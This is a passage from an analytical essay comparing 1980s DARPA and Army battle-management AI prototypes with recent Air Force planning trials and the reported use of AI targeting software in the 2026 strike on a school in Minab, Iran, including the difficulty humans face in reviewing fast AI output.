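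McKeown's second report gives the best evidence of what the prototype did well. Officers liked ALBM most when it gave them facts and left the judgment to them. The six officers who had judged the route finder also rated the 19 terrain displays, and found eight usable and 11 borderline or unusable. They gave the highest ratings to displays that measured the distance along a path, showed elevations and marked where vehicles could drive. The three officers who reviewed the comparison tool likewise valued its access to terrain data much more than its rankings.

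Even these simpler functions ran on fragile software. Rappold, a specialist in designing systems for human users, checked the prototype against 152 questions drawn from design guidelines. It often locked up, and the user had to restart it and lost all the data from the session. Only one tool let the user cancel an action in progress. Users worked with a mouse, windows and menus. Rappold and Flanagan describe no way to ask questions in English, although battle management was supposed to drive DARPA's research on that ability.

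### No sign of a fielded system

The Army planned to install the finished tools in its Maneuver Control System, part of a wider network of command computers. In January 1993 the institute presented its findings to Lockheed, MITRE and the Army offices involved, and later that month to a brigadier general at Fort Leavenworth. McKeown advised improving the route finder and the terrain displays before giving them to units. Flanagan advised the Army to reconsider whether the projection tool was worth its cost.

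No public account appears to show that ALBM became part of the Maneuver Control System or that a unit used it in operations. By then it also had a competitor in Warrior, a system the Army had used in the 1991 Gulf War. One officer told McKeown that Warrior could do something similar to ALBM's route finding.

The Army kept pursuing the idea. According to its *Advanced Tactical Computer Science and Sensor Technology*, a budget document for fiscal 1998, it was still planning to demonstrate prototype decision aids in 1999, 13 years after DARPA and the Army chose their contractors. These included tools for wargaming and for analyzing courses of action. The document does not mention ALBM, though some of ALBM's software may have survived under another name.

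## What the two programs can tell us about AI in command today

DARPA let Strategic Computing fade without accounting for it. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury 2020) reports that the program no longer appeared in annual reports or testimony to Congress after 1988. Congressional auditors noticed in 1993 that DARPA had moved on to high-performance computing, but Congress never asked what the $1 billion had bought. Writers have since drawn different lessons from the program.

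### Useful parts, no system

Speech recognition and software for understanding English met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments.

DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose expert system that developers could fill with knowledge about any subject. The system needed to chain rules together, reason with uncertain evidence and coordinate several programs working on one problem. Researchers had achieved each of these abilities separately but could not combine them. The fighter pilot's assistant had a similar problem. According to Good Science Project, the assistant's expert systems each pursued a separate goal and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so Lockheed devised a way for the software to infer what the pilot was trying to do.

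Strategic Computing therefore produced useful components but not the machine intelligence it had promised, which bears out Kahn's doubts about specifying products in advance.

The program's defenders cite DART, software that planned the movement of troops and cargo, as a counterexample. They say its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing. The claim usually traces back to DARPA, which had an obvious interest in it, and rarely comes with a calculation outsiders can check. Even if the claim is true, DART succeeded at the same kind of work as FRESH, keeping track of the military's own people and equipment.

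Salisbury treats the program as a warning to the Pentagon not to promise too much for AI, and quotes critics who in 1984 saw in the plan "unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". The warning is fair, but Salisbury's list of what worked leaves out FRESH, and one of the essay's technical lessons no longer holds. Salisbury observed that more computing power had not produced general-purpose AI, which was true of the methods of the 1980s. Since then, the combination of far more computing power and models that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules has produced it.

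Good Science Project, which writes for people who run research agencies like DARPA, takes naval battle management as a model. It says that working beside the fleet's staff gave the developers quick feedback, clear requirements and a customer who wanted the product. All of that helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation for the program's success. FRESH also had an easier job. The pilot's assistant involved its users throughout too, and the Army's AI cells worked closely with ALBM's contractors, but neither system reached the field, as far as the public record shows.

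Critics of military AI still raise the older objections too. Lucy Suchman, who wrote the 1984 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with two co-authors, has more recently written about Project Maven, the Pentagon effort behind the targeting software that the United States used in Iran in 2026.

### Planning trials in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has run something close to a modern test of DARPA's 1983 idea. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams build AI tools for one step of a battle manager's work, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of people working unaided. Developers watch people use the software and revise it as they go, much as developers did at Pearl Harbor in the 1980s.

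The second trial, in 2025, gave crews a set of identified targets and asked which aircraft and weapons should strike them. People working by hand produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate about 400 times higher, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). However, a major general on the project told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather.

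The Air Force's official account is more favorable to the software. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also mentions a case in which one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be right if the officers' own plans were often flawed, but neither gives the error rates for people and software side by side.

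The Air Force did publish such figures for the third trial, held in September 2025. American, British and Canadian personnel had an hour to solve problems such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting Navy ship. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of data such as how likely each missile was to defeat a given target.

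A trial in May 2026, known as MASH, then joined several steps together. The table shows the main results of these three experiments.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, 2025 | Choose weapons for known targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some unworkable |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Plan responses to unfamiliar problems | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Up to 90% faster; best tool 97% viable |
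| MASH, May 2026 | Identify a problem, match forces to it and plan | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one officer's account |

The DASH-3 figures come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons to treat them with caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations best, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced staff would probably score well above 48% on its usual work.

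The company that built the best tool had also helped it by cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people in general. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or explains how the judges decided that a plan was viable. The trial is good evidence that AI can outperform hurried people on unfamiliar problems when the data have been prepared for it. But it covered only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

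MASH connected separate tools, the sort of integration that Strategic Computing failed to achieve. One tool identified and categorized what appeared in the incoming data, a second matched available forces to it, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies had built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. But the Air Force was still analyzing the data from MASH when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, and the article gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

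The Air Force has since made the scenarios harder. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial in which the rules of engagement changed partway through, but again does not report speed or plan quality.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military has already used AI planning software on a large scale in war. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence in a single program, where officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. This reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

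The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

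Accounts differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

On that first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show a wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

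The military had information that could have prevented the strike. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share it, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes. The targeting platform also displayed warnings, but officials ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

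Accounts differ on how much Maven was to blame for the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error in wartime. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven all contributed. The French site Developpez.com summarized that report under the headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which goes further than the findings by blaming Palantir's AI for the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

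As of 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared, the Pentagon had not published the findings that might settle the matter. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has held it since. Members of Congress publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

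### Why the old technical limits no longer apply

FRESH and ALBM ran on hand-written rules and could not account for anything their designers had left out, such as the bridges missing from ALBM's route finder. A modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so a programmer does not need to write a rule saying that a tank may be too heavy for a bridge. It can also interpret a commander's intent written in ordinary English.

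Developers also spend far less time collecting experts' knowledge, and the DASH-2 teams built their tools in two weeks. An ordinary laptop now exceeds the computing speed that DARPA wanted for a carrier group. ALBM's two-hour target for a corps plan, which it never publicly met, is therefore not evidence of what software can do today.

The 1984 critics' warning about unanticipated situations is also somewhat less convincing now. In DASH-3, people had more trouble with unfamiliar problems than the best tool did, although the tool's developers had prepared the briefing for it.

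More AI might even have saved the school in Minab. Semafor's reporting indicates that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, which a reviewer could have noticed by comparing them with older ones. Software can make that comparison for every target on a list without fatigue. Central Command seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

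All this means that AI's earlier failure in command is not enough to show that it will fail again. The 1980s record is more useful for the difficulties it shows with the data, the tests and the people who used the software, and a more capable model does not remove these.

### What still carries over

The Air Force has improved on the Navy's record with FRESH in one important respect, by trying to measure the quality of plans as well as the time saved. But a "viable" plan in DASH-3 is only one that could work, and a commander also needs to know whether it is worth carrying out. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused such strikes with victory.

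One of the tasks AI has done best, matching a weapon to an identified target, resembles the 1980s task of matching a ship to a mission. In both, the planner knows what is available and what the job requires. DASH-2 supplied the targets, and DASH-3 supplied the odds that each weapon would succeed. Working out what the enemy is doing, or whether a building belongs to the enemy, is a different problem, and the fatal mistake in Minab was misidentifying a building. MASH included a tool for identifying what appeared in the data, but the Air Force has not reported how often it was right.

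FRESH's unreliable equipment lists were a milder form of the same weakness. A modern model will reason better from the facts it receives, but if the record lists a school as a naval facility, better reasoning may only produce a more convincing plan to attack the school. Part of the solution is dull administrative work, such as connecting databases and making sure someone acts on warnings about old information.

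Secrecy makes this harder to test. CAT's developers invented data because they could not see the Navy's, and DASH-3 used unclassified approximations because approving new software for classified networks might have taken months. The Air Force says it has designed the later trials so that successful tools can move to those networks. It has not yet reported results from them, and the 97% score comes from clean, specially prepared data.

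A language model's recommendations are harder to trace than FRESH's were, because the model has no list of readable rules behind them. It can write an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Officers today may therefore have to rely much more on testing the system beforehand and checking its facts independently.

Checking solutions takes time, and faster software produces more of them to check. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. Software can filter and rank the options first, as FRESH did with ships, but then the commander depends on the ranking as well as the plans.

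The pace of the strikes on Iran raises the same difficulty. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on them at once, so each target could have had longer than that, but checking them all carefully would have required many reviewers. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the school, according to EconoTimes. If so, that person may have had little chance of catching the mistake because, as Semafor points out, reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
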